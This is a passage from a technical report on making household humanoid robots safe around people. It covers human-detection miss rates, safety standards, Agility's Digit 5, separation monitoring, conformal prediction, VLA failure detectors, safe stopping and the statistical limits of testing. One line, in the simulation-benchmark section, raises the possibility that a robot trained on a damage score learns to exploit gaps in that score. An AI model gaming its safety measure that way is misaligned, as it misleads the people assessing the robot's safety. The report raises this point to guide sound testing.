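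Most sensors on the robot cannot detect a person behind a closed door. *Collaborative Fall Detection and Response using Wi-Fi Sensing and Mobile Companion* (Meng, 2024) describes a system that uses disturbances in Wi-Fi signals to detect a fall that may be out of sight, then sends a robot to help. The same signals might warn a robot that someone is about to come out of the bathroom, but Meng designed the system to find people who have fallen, and a delay of a few seconds matters much less in that case.

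Factories avoid many blind spots by mounting sensors around the robot. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross describe separation monitoring as a task for external observer systems built into the work area. A household robot mostly has to carry its own sensors, and its arms and whatever it is holding can block their view. A camera in every room could cover these blind spots, but few families will want that.

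Touch-sensitive skin detects a person too late to prevent contact, but it has no blind spots where it covers the robot, and it works in the dark. Proximity sensors in the robot's surface react slightly earlier. They are not much help when a person is walking at full speed, but they suit slow work at close range, such as reaching past someone at the sink.

Combining sensors helps if they miss different people. Adding radar to a camera would help in the dark hallway, since radar needs no light. It would help less with someone asleep under a blanket on the floor, who is hard for the camera to recognise and moves too little for the radar to detect easily.

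### How often detectors miss children

Most evidence on detectors missing people comes from research on self-driving cars. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which annotators had marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult. On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percent higher for children than for adults (apparently percentage points, since the study reports gaps between miss rates). The gaps between men and women and between people with lighter and darker skin were far smaller overall, at 1.19 and 0.44 percent, although the detectors missed more women than men at night.

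These were fairly easy images, because the researchers counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. The detectors are also several years old, and newer ones are much better. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) compared two generations of detectors on 13,537 images and found that average recall for people rose from 0.380 to 0.622. Recall is the share of people found, but this version also penalises badly placed outlines, so a score of 0.622 does not mean that the new detector missed 38 percent of the people. The study does not give separate results for children, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed.

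There is good reason to think some of it remains for the very young. *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation* (2026) explains why software trained on pictures of adults does worse on infants. Babies have shorter limbs and much larger heads for their bodies, and they lie in positions that rarely appear in the large collections of training images, such as with their legs bent up over the chest. Makers of home robots can and should collect more pictures of babies.

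Furniture also makes adults harder to detect. A kitchen counter, for example, hides the lower body of anyone standing behind it. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head.

Bricher and Müller filmed one person standing, sitting and moving at various distances. In certain poses, the recognition software they tested did not find the person. The methods that track separate body parts had trouble with the outstretched arms of someone sitting far from the camera, a pose similar to reaching from a sofa for a mug. Beyond about five metres, errors in position exceeded half a metre.

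None of these studies measured how often a robot fails to notice a person before coming too close, which a household robot's maker needs to know. A detector that misses someone in one frame may find them in the next, so the miss rate for a whole approach can be far lower than the rate for single images. But if a pose or a blanket caused the miss, the detector will probably miss the person in the next 20 frames too.

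### Why a neural network seldom qualifies as a safety sensor

ISO 13849-1 grades the safety functions of machinery by performance level, from a to e. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e less than one per ten million. Safety-rated laser scanners can reach level d, partly because they test themselves continuously and signal the robot to stop if a test fails.

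If people walk up to a household robot 20 times a day and its neural network misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss someone once every 500 days, or 12,000 hours, on average. That would be an outstanding detector, but the limit for level d is more than 80 times stricter.

The comparison is rough, because the failure rates in the standard refer mainly to hardware failures. When a network fails to detect a crawling child, the hardware may be working properly. Engineers normally deal with design errors by specifying exactly what the software must do and checking that it does it. Nobody can specify what a person looks like in every pose and under every blanket, so engineers have no complete specification to check the network against.

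A designer also has to establish the longest time the software could take, how many faults the system itself catches, and whether one cause could disable two supposedly independent parts. Bricher and Müller discuss these requirements and state that their system is neither certified nor ready for use. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* argues that engineers can evaluate the sensors and safety controller by established methods. However, it claims no certified level for the complete humanoid, because nobody has validated a failure rate for the robot's reaction.

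New guidance may help. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* mentions ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions. The company wants developers to measure how well a model performs, detect when it fails, and keep monitoring it after delivery.

Until such methods mature, a maker can limit the network's role. A certified scanner could hold the robot to a slow speed near anything it detects, while the network could only add caution, for example by stopping the robot when the object is a baby. If the network misses the baby, the robot is still moving slowly. The drawback is that the robot also moves slowly near furniture.

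### Agility's Digit 5 at work

The best-known attempt to build human detection into a humanoid robot comes from warehouses. Agility Robotics recounts that by the third generation of its robot Digit, the only certified protection was a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Later versions had an onboard safety computer and could come to a controlled stop before the power cut out. Agility still kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

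In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people. New sensors and AI software detect people, and the robot can move out of the way, stop or sit down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, has said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

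Lowering the body makes sense for a legged robot because it then has less far to fall, but doing so takes time. If it took two seconds, a person walking at the standard speed would cover 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect them from further away than that. This is often possible in warehouse aisles, but in a flat, the person may come through a door one metre away.

Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety", which means working in the same space as people at a safe distance, not hand to hand with them. Agility's account gives no miss rate, detection distance or time the robot needs to sit down, so outsiders cannot yet judge how reliable the behaviour is. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but its earlier robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are poor evidence of how well the robots detect people.

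The robot will also rely on sensors outside its own body. Agility is working with FORT Robotics on this external sensing and on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), which gives 2027 as the year Digit 5 will ship. NVIDIA, whose computing platform runs Digit's human detection, has released software for such external sensors in early access.

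Agility expects humanoids to reach homes through industry and says that homes will require more advanced technology and much more evidence. It is probably right, because factories can train their staff and keep toddlers out. But Agility sells to factories, so it also has a commercial reason to say this.

### What if someone is always close?

The kitchen calculation points to a serious objection to stopping the robot whenever a person is near, which is that it would be idle when its owners want help. In a small flat, someone is within two or three metres of the robot for most of the evening, and the distance falls to zero when it hands someone a cup.

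One option is to have the robot slow down gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple scheme for factories in which the robot runs at full speed when people are outside a warning field, stops when someone enters a smaller protective field, and changes speed in proportion to the person's distance in between. The separation formula gives the highest speed allowed at each distance. The table uses the same reaction time and allowances as before.

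| Gap to the person | Hands empty, hard braking | Carrying tea, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.33 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0 | 0 |

The robot can now do useful work in the occupied kitchen when its hands are empty. It can still carry tea slowly across the room, but a side table that someone can reach from the sofa is likely to be within half a metre of them, so the robot will probably have to wait until they lean away before putting the mug down there.

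Better prediction of people's movements could recover some of the lost speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that robots halt unnecessarily because the usual filters assume a person keeps moving at constant speed. Their filter also uses the person's acceleration to predict how small the gap would become during an emergency stop. Of their two versions, the one that adjusts the robot's speed and limits its detours strayed 63 percent less from the planned path, which would be useful in a narrow hallway. Toddlers will be harder to predict than factory workers because they stop and turn without warning.

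The other way to handle the last half metre is to permit contact and limit its force. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) presents separation and contact rules side by side, both as limits on speed. Bricher and Müller combine them. When someone comes within the separation distance, their robot slows to a speed at which a collision should stay below the pain limits, and keeps working. When tested tightening screws next to a worker, it finished up to 35 percent sooner than a robot that always moved at the slow speed, and over 15 percent sooner than one with a laser scanner. The test involved one person and one task.

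This is the most convincing reply for a home, where slowness usually matters little. Even at 0.15 metres per second, the eight-metre trip with the tea would take only 53 seconds. A limit on speed and force also protects people whom the sensors miss, but even a gentle bump can spill hot tea on them. When the robot carries hot or sharp things, it still needs to detect people and distinguish children from adults. If it cannot distinguish them, it should assume the person is a child, because a mistake would only mean that an adult has to fetch a cup from the counter.

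The robot could also do its chores in empty rooms. Laundry, dishes and tidying can wait until everyone is at work or asleep, and a robot that has all night can work slowly. It still has to check that the room is empty, including that nobody is asleep under a blanket. But it can spend several minutes looking, and it can stop if a door sensor detects someone coming in. Unattended work has its own risks. For example, if the robot leaves a cloth on a burner, nobody will be there to smell the smoke.

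Rooms are also least often empty in homes where people need the most help. A frail person who is home all day may want the robot to bring tea, pick things up from the floor and steady them as they stand, and nearly all of this happens within arm's reach of the person.

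## Recognising the edge of the domain and stopping safely

Conditions in a home will sometimes fall outside any operating domain a maker defines. The lid comes off the mug, the cat gets out of the bedroom, or a guest mops the floor. The domain protects people only if the robot notices that a condition no longer holds and then reaches a safe state, one it can maintain without causing harm, before anyone gets hurt.

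A robot may have little time to recognise the edge of its domain and stop safely. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a car that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead on a clear day. When it starts to snow, the same distance becomes unsafe because the car can no longer brake as hard. The car then has to work out whether it could still avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, and how long it needs to restore a safe distance. If it cannot do these things well enough, it should abandon the trip and carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over.

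Taking the lid off a mug has a similar effect on a household robot. Suppose the robot is carrying tea at 0.5 metres per second, 1.5 metres from a person. With the lid on, it can brake hard and needs 1.14 metres of separation under the formula described earlier. With the lid off, it has to brake gently and needs 2.43 metres. To be safe again at 1.5 metres, it must slow to about 0.28 metres per second, which takes roughly two-thirds of a second including its reaction time. If the person walks toward it in that time, it may be unable to avoid bumping into them without spilling the tea.

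### How a robot can notice

The simplest method is to check the stated conditions one by one. The robot measures the light, the path's width and its battery, and stops if a value is out of range. Engineers can test each check separately, and the owner can find out which condition failed. But the checks cover only what somebody wrote down and a sensor can measure, so they would all pass while a child was reaching for a cloth with a mug on it.

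Detectors of unfamiliar input are meant to catch some of what the list leaves out. They learn what camera images or a network's internal signals look like during successful runs, and raise an alarm when later ones differ too much. This approach suits a robot that only folds towels, but *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, argues that it is too strict for generalist robots, which often encounter new tasks. VLAs succeed at 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent of new ones, so a robot that stopped at everything new would abandon many tasks it could have done.

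The study's own detector predicts failure instead. The researchers found that a failing VLA's internal signals looked alike even across different tasks, and they trained a small network to turn those signals into a failure score. In simulated tasks that were new to the detector, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78 times in 100, where guessing would give 50. The figure for a leading detector of unfamiliar input was 71, although the two had been almost equally good on familiar tasks.

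A robot can also use its own confidence to judge when to stop, provided that confidence matches how often it succeeds. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a perfectly calibrated robot as one that succeeds in 80 percent of the trials where it reports 80 percent confidence, and likewise for every other value. In practice, vision-language-action models fall short of this. The study proposes two lightweight corrections, combining the confidence from several wordings of the same instruction and rescaling the confidence for each part of the action.

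### Asking when several actions are plausible

Conformal prediction derives a guarantee from confidence values that may be badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to robots that plan with language models. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model assigns to each. It keeps the plausible options and asks a person if more than one is left.

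The calculation determines what counts as plausible. Here it is with invented numbers and a target of 80 percent:

1. The maker collects nine requests, labels the correct option for each, and records the model's confidence in that option: 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.12.
2. With N examples and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the confidence in place ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the highest. Here that is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉, or the eighth place, so the threshold is 0.31.
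3. For a new request, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.31.

Suppose someone asks the robot for their tea and there are several drinks on the counter. The model gives the blue mug a score of 0.48, the white mug 0.37, a glass 0.10 and "not listed" 0.05. Both mugs pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to bring. If the blue mug had scored 0.83 and the white one 0.12, only the blue mug would have passed, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

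The guarantee assumes that the new request is drawn from the same source as the nine examples. The model's confidence in the correct option is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places it reaches the threshold, so the robot keeps the correct option at least 80 percent of the time. This holds even if the model is poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans still met the target, but the system asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

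A lower target error rate, ε, requires more labelled examples, at least 1/ε − 1. A 5 percent error rate requires at least 19, and a rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer, the robot would have to keep every option and always ask for help. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also made the threshold stricter in case the sample was unrepresentative.

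KnowNo was tested on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. One request was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. The target was to choose a correct plan in 85 percent of trials, and the robot did so in 87 percent, compared with 62 percent when it never asked for help. But it completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the movement of the arm. It also asked for help in two-thirds of the trials. The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, but a person who is asked this often may start to pick the first answer without reading the rest. Newer models should need to ask less.

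Long tasks are also difficult because the chance of an error grows with each step. If each of ten independent steps has a 90 percent chance of keeping the correct option, the chance of keeping it throughout is only 35 percent. Ren and colleagues therefore score a whole sequence by its least confident step. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) similarly uses the worst score from each trip to calibrate robots that follow spoken routes, because the standard method loses its guarantee when steps depend on each other. *CPNav* (2026) uses calibrated sets of actions to guide a robot searching for objects in places it has never seen.

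The most important limitation of conformal prediction for an operating domain is that its guarantee assumes new requests come from the same source as the calibration examples. This assumption is reasonable inside the domain, but it no longer holds outside, so the guarantee no longer applies. Conformal prediction therefore works well for choosing between two mugs on an ordinary day, but it can't be the robot's only means of recognising that it has left its domain.

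### Alarms for VLAs

A robot can also use a conformal threshold to decide when a failure score is high enough that it should stop. *SAFE* calibrates its threshold on successful runs so that at most a chosen share of them set off an alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026), which is meant to find the moment a robot starts to go wrong, does the same. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee.

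*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals. One reliably detects many failures in which the robot behaves dangerously, and the other can react before the movement becomes erratic. The system raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold, which should catch more failures than either signal alone but also produces false alarms from both.

A safety assessor would want a guarantee that limits both false alarms and missed warnings. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide one. They trained a detector only on what happened before each failure, so that it would learn the warning signs rather than what a failed task looks like. They then chose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps false alarms below one limit and early detections above another. The detector adds less than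 a millisecond per step.

On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run where the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57 to 71 percent of runs for other detectors. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86 percent of certified runs, compared with 0 to 21 percent for the other detectors. This is a big improvement, but the limit still failed in at least 14 percent of certified runs on new tasks, so it is not yet a strong guarantee for a generalist robot.

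Even good detectors can produce mostly false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose a robot does 30 errands a day and one in 100 fails. A detector that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of successes raises about three alarms a day, and only one in 12 is real. Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate a bound on the chance that a flagged run is really failing, which would help an owner decide how seriously to take an alarm.

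These detectors all look for failed tasks, so they can miss a harmful task that the robot completes. If a robot is told to put medicine next to a baby and does so, its failure score may stay low throughout.

### What counts as unfamiliar?

If a small network was trained on 10,000 pictures of towels, engineers can measure how much a new picture differs from the training pictures. Sinha and colleagues ask what counts as outside the training data when that data is the internet. Robot makers also often build on another company's language or vision model and cannot inspect its training data. Another classic method is to train several copies of a network and check whether they disagree, but this takes too much compute for models of this size.

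A VLA is also trained on at least two very different datasets. The data for its language backbone probably includes thousands of pictures of toddlers beside coffee tables, while its demonstrations of arm movements may include none, so the scene can be familiar to one part of the network and new to another. Combinations make this worse, since ordinary objects can be arranged in a way that nobody has photographed.

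Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to danger. A mug with a strange pattern is new but harmless, and an insulated mug of boiling tea looks the same as one of cold tea. A better safety test is probably whether anything has changed that a safeguard depends on, such as the robot's stopping distance or the path to the nearest table. This can be checked even if nobody knows what was in the training data. A high unfamiliarity score is still a good reason for the robot to slow down and look again.

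### When stopping causes the harm

A household robot that notices the edge of its domain in time cannot always stop safely by cutting its power. The traditional emergency stop does this, which is right for an industrial arm bolted to the floor, but a robot with two legs would fall over, and a hand that relies on power to grip would drop what it is holding.

The table shows why no single response works everywhere.

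| Situation | Cutting the power | Freezing | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in mid-stride with a full mug | It falls with the tea | It may tip over | Finish the step, then put the mug down |
| Arm holding a mug above someone's lap | The arm may sag or the hand may open | The mug stays above the lap | Move it slowly aside, then put it down |
| Person leaning on the robot's arm | They may lose their support | The support lasts until the battery runs out | Help them sit down |

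In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied when a humanoid can stop safely. Their fallback controller is designed to bring the robot to a stable standing pose, and they define a state as stoppable if the controller would probably succeed without a fall or a collision. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid as it took an object from a cart, carried it away and released it, then simulated the fallback from many moments in those recordings. They trained a neural network on the results to predict whether the robot could stop safely from a given moment.

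On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 percent of the unsafe states but raised a false alarm in 30.0 percent of the safe ones. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or releasing the object, and low while it was walking. In the simulations, the usual problem was the upper body hitting something as the robot returned to its standing pose. A household robot spends much of its working time in such positions, with its arms over a counter or inside a cupboard.

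When the researchers increased the friction of the simulated floor, the share of unsafe states that the network recognised fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent. Because its feet slipped less, the robot was more likely to tip over as it braked. Something similar might happen in a home when a robot steps from a wooden floor onto a rubber mat.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99 percent of unsafe states, as the network did in simulation with a stricter threshold, meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety grade. That seems much too generous. The figure comes from one task in one simulated workspace, and with that threshold the network also classified 38 percent of safe states as unsafe.

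Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that returning to the standing pose can be risky if people are close, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. For example, a robot holding a mug of tea would spill it by lowering its arms to its sides. Laboratory staff can attach the standing robot to a harness before they switch it off, but a family has no harness, so a home humanoid needs a way to sit or kneel before its battery runs out.

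### Stopping without a spill

The load can make a stop dangerous even if the robot stays upright. In *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) ran the water-carrying test mentioned earlier, using a Franka arm and a cylinder 8 cm wide, filled with water to a height of 10 cm. They triggered an emergency stop when the arm was near its top speed, which works out at about 0.49 metres per second. That is close to the speed limit for carrying tea in the example domain.

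The controller models the water as a pendulum that swings when the container accelerates. Twenty times a second, it plans the next two seconds of a possible stop, searching for the fastest stop that keeps the water's tilt within five degrees, so a plan is ready when an emergency comes. The comparison controller had the same penalty for jerky movement but no model of the water.

| Controller | Time to stop | Greatest tilt of the water |
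|---|---|---|
| No model of the water | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct model | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Pendulum 50 percent too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |
| Pendulum 50 percent too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |

Without the model, the water spilled. The length of the pendulum depends on the container's width and how full it is, and the last two rows show what happens if the robot misjudges these. Overestimating the length was the dangerous error, and the simulation predicted a tilt of only 5.5 degrees for it instead of 8.1. Assessors should therefore be cautious about spill tests done only in simulation.

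At 22.3 degrees, the water rose 16 millimetres up the side of the cylinder, compared with about 4 millimetres at 5.3 degrees. In this test, leaving two centimetres empty below the rim would have prevented the spill without any new software. Filling the mug less is a simple safeguard if the robot can check the level.

The test covered only one trajectory. The method assumes that the water is level with the container when the stop begins, so a VLA that carries the mug jerkily would undermine it. The method also treats all directions as equally safe, though a swerve toward the sofa is worse than one toward the wall. Hynninen and Kyrki add that real mugs have more complicated shapes, for which the pendulum may be hard to tune or may not work at all.

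### Open-world safety

Tsai and colleagues propose a standard called open-world safety, which allows a robot to fail at its task but not to harm anyone. They call a harmless failure safe non-completion, and want testers to distinguish it from unsafe failures and from unnecessary refusals. If the robot is already holding a mug, refusing to continue is not enough, because it still has to put the mug somewhere.

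The safety argument rests on two properties that must hold from the request until the robot has finished or recovered. Protection validity means that the active constraints are right for the present situation and for what has happened before. A robot lacks it if, for example, it no longer has a record that a cloth is dirty. Protection viability means that the robot can still satisfy those constraints. This property is missing when a robot has detected that a mug is full but is too close to a person to stop gently.

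A robot can fail to recognise the edge of its domain and fail to stop safely at the same time. In one thought experiment, a robot makes the same delivery with an empty container and then with a full one, and each time a person steps into its path. At 0.5 metres per second, with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, it needs about 18 centimetres to stop with the empty container and 35 with the full one. If the person appears 25 centimetres ahead, the robot can stop safely only with the empty container. If it discovers only then that the container is full, it learns the right constraint too late to obey it.

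Tsai and colleagues therefore propose that fast reactions should not wait for slow reasoning. In an earlier example, the vision-language model that inferred safety rules took about four seconds per answer, while the gentle stop takes 1.2 seconds including the reaction. The slow model has to work out before the trip that the tea is hot and the mug is full, and pass that on to the fast controller. Keeping the model and controller consistent as the situation changes is an open problem. The paper's examples and proposed safeguards are a research plan. It reports no new experiments, so it is unknown whether they would work together in a real kitchen.

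Open-world safety seems to contradict the view that a maker can claim safety only inside a stated domain. Supporters of that view would argue that evidence always comes from particular conditions, so a claim about every unfamiliar situation has no evidence for most of what it covers. Tsai and colleagues partly accept this argument. They do not promise safety in every possible home, and they call narrower limits on where a robot works "complementary" to their approach.

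The domain view has a weakness too, because a written condition does not keep a toddler behind a door. When the toddler comes out, the robot is outside its domain and still has to handle the tea safely. The two positions are compatible if the maker defines the two domains suggested earlier and supports each with its own evidence. Delivering the tea might require a seated adult and a clear path to the sofa, while putting it down safely might require only a working arm, 35 centimetres to stop, and a flat surface out of small children's reach.

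The two standards still conflict over a hazard that neither domain's description includes. If it hurts someone, a maker that claimed safety only in a stated domain can reply that it promised nothing about that hazard, while by the standard of open-world safety the robot has failed. A family would surely agree that the robot failed, but an assessor can certify only claims about a stated domain. Open-world safety is therefore a good goal for designers, but a maker should not advertise it as a property its robot already has.

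### Handing over to a remote operator

When a robot reaches the edge of its domain, it can also ask a person elsewhere to take control. A person can recognise a toddler's intentions or an unfamiliar container better than most software can. Companies such as 1X already offer remote help with difficult chores.

Delay rules out relying on a remote operator in an emergency. Suppose the video and commands together take 0.3 seconds, and the operator needs five seconds to look around and understand the scene. A robot that kept moving at half a metre per second would travel more than two and a half metres before anyone steered it. It must therefore reach a safe state by itself, after which the operator can help it finish the task or put the mug away. It must also be able to do this without Wi-Fi, because a Wi-Fi failure may be what cut off the operator. Scheduled help, which 1X provides, suits planned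 tasks such as laundry but not unexpected events such as a toddler appearing.

Responding to alarms takes a lot of operators' time. At the invented alarm rates above, 10,000 robots would raise about 32,000 alarms a day. At two minutes each, these would occupy 135 people for full eight-hour shifts, and 11 alarms in 12 would be false. Operators who see that many false alarms are likely to become careless about the real ones. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that hand over too readily can overwhelm their operators and lose much of the benefit of being autonomous. Requests will also bunch together, because many households want dinner at the same time.

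Privacy problems are harder to solve by hiring more staff. Sinha and colleagues describe a Roomba that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020, and screenshots later appeared on Facebook. A humanoid has better cameras and goes into more rooms. The scenes it has trouble interpreting may also be the most private, such as a person lying on the bathroom floor or a child running around undressed.

A maker can reduce the intrusion by blurring faces, sending a still image instead of video, or having the robot ask someone in the home before contacting an operator. However, blurring may hide whether a person is in pain, a still image does not show who is moving, and the only person at home may be asleep or a young child. The owner could also forbid remote access, but the robot would then have to put the tea on the nearest safe surface and wait until somebody came home.

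## What tests can show and how a safety case uses them

Rachman and colleagues consider a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 100 of them wrong. To make only one mistake a year, it could get only one in 3.65 million movements wrong. A maker can't show that with a few hundred trials, even if all of them succeed.

Suppose a robot fails with probability p each time it carries a drink. The chance that it completes n independent trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n trips without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Three hundred trips without a failure put this upper limit at 1 percent, and three million put it at one in a million. At four drinks a day, one household would need about 2,000 years to make three million trips, and 10,000 households would need 75 days. One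 failure in 300 trips raises the upper limit from 1 to about 1.6 percent.

By this formula, even the best recent trial in real homes puts only a loose upper limit on the injury rate. If none of the 121 folding jobs that Sunday Robotics' Memo did in autumn 2026 hurt anyone, the limit is still about 2.5 percent per job. That would allow two or three injuries a year in a home that does 100 loads, though the true rate is surely far lower.

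The formula also assumes that trips are independent and take place under the same range of conditions. If 300 trips take place in 30 kitchens, ten in each, and failures depend mainly on the kitchen (because of a glossy floor, for instance), the effective sample size is about 30. The limit is then 3/30, so the robot could still fail in one kitchen in ten. The count starts at zero for a new task and, strictly speaking, after each software update, because new software may behave differently in every room.

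### How low a failure rate is low enough?

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable for an individual, and one in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should have to tolerate. A household that orders four drinks a day makes 1,460 trips a year, so a one-in-a-million limit would mean no more than one fatal trip in about 1.5 billion. Confirming that by trials alone would take 4.4 billion trips, which 10,000 robots making four trips a day would need 300 years to complete.

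Spilled tea is rarely fatal, so a maker would also need limits for serious burns, minor scalds and stained carpets. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) don't set these limits in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Their method, from the University of York, assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". They explain that this is hard because people may judge the risk from an autonomous machine differently from the same risk without one, and because someone has to weigh the new risks against the benefits.

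### Questions and simulated kitchens

Sinha and colleagues point out that testing dangerous situations with real robots is dangerous, slow and costly. They conclude that a generalist robot's safety case has to rely on offline tests, such as questions and simulations, and that the main challenge is making those tests trustworthy enough.

The cheapest tests to run, such as ASIMOV, consist of questions for the robot's model. They work well when the request and the first image already reveal the danger, as when someone asks a robot to pour bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can block the request before the arm moves. But Chang and colleagues found that models can identify an instruction as dangerous when asked and still carry it out. A good score on these tests is therefore evidence that the model can identify dangerous instructions, and the maker needs other tests to show how the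 robot behaves.

Simulators let a robot act and fail without breaking anything. Most score only whether the robot finished the task, so Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added a measure of damage. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100. At each step of the simulation, mechanical damage reduces it by

d = Λ max(α F∥ + β F⊥ − E, 0)

F∥ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock, and F⊥ is the remaining force, as in a squeeze. The weights α and β set how much each force counts. E is the load the object can bear unharmed, which is lower for an egg than for a saucepan, and Λ is how fast damage builds up beyond that load. Similar formulas cover heat and liquids, but only in one of the two simulators.

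The benchmark has 32 household tasks, most of which have a tempting shortcut that risks damage. Balaji and colleagues ran GR00T, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, on some of the tasks without extra training.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on the microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on the stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
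| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would think this robot was good at opening microwaves. The second column depends on thresholds that people set by hand for each object, so its exact values mean less than the size of the gap between the columns. It counts damage to objects and the robot, but not injuries to people.

Damage scores can also improve a robot. When Balaji and colleagues penalised damage during training, a robot that moved a cup of water went from 20 to 100 percent safe success in simulation. To test whether such gains transfer to a real arm, they compared two policies. One had learned from all the demonstrations that people recorded without seeing the damage score, and the other from a set without the damaging runs. In 20 trials each of shelving a cereal box and pouring water, the first behaved unsafely 75 percent of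 the time and the second 15 percent. With so few trials, the second policy's true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 38 percent. A maker that trains on a damage score should also test with a different one, since the robot may have learned to exploit gaps in the first.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, check rules about the order of events. One rule requires every object the robot releases to come to rest:

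G (released → F settled)

G again means "at every moment", and F means "at some later point". A mug that rolls off the table after the robot lets go of it breaks the rule, even if the robot had already completed its task. The researchers tested seven robot models on up to 90 simulated tasks, with 50 runs per task.

A robot that never picks anything up never drops anything, so an incapable robot can look safe if we only count violations. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied, such as each release of an object. By this measure, the more successful models were also safer on simple tabletop tasks. On more complex kitchen tasks, the more successful models tended to be slightly less safe, though with only five models this could be chance.

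Long tasks had about 0.075 violations per occasion, compared with 0.03 for the shortest. At the higher rate, a chore with 20 occasions would have one or two violations, though many would be minor, such as brushing against a shelf. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful runs had more violations per occasion than the average run (about 0.10 against 0.06), so a maker that checked only failed runs would have missed them.

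The rules are easy to check in simulation because the program tracks the exact position of every object and which objects are touching. A real robot would have to infer this from its sensors. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their violation rates apply to other robots.

A maker also wants to know which conditions affect a robot's performance most. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) changed 15 factors one at a time, including the lighting, the camera angle, the wording of the request, and the weight, shape and position of the object. Three VLAs attempted each of ten tasks 25 times under each condition, or about 4,000 runs per model. On average, using an object the model had never seen had the largest effect, followed by changing the object's position. Changes in lighting and blur had the smallest effects.

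For the tea task, this suggests that a maker should set stricter limits on the mug than on the lighting. That conclusion is only tentative, because the benchmark measures task progress rather than safety. Poor light may hardly affect the robot's grip on a mug but still prevent it from seeing a toddler. The models tested are also more than a year old.

The researchers checked this benchmark against reality with nearly 800 pairs of matching trials, one real and one simulated, across seven tasks and five kinds of change. Progress in simulation closely tracked progress on the real robot. This supports using the simulator to compare robots or conditions, but 800 pairs are too few to show that it accurately simulates a one-in-a-million spill.

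### Generated videos and edited photographs

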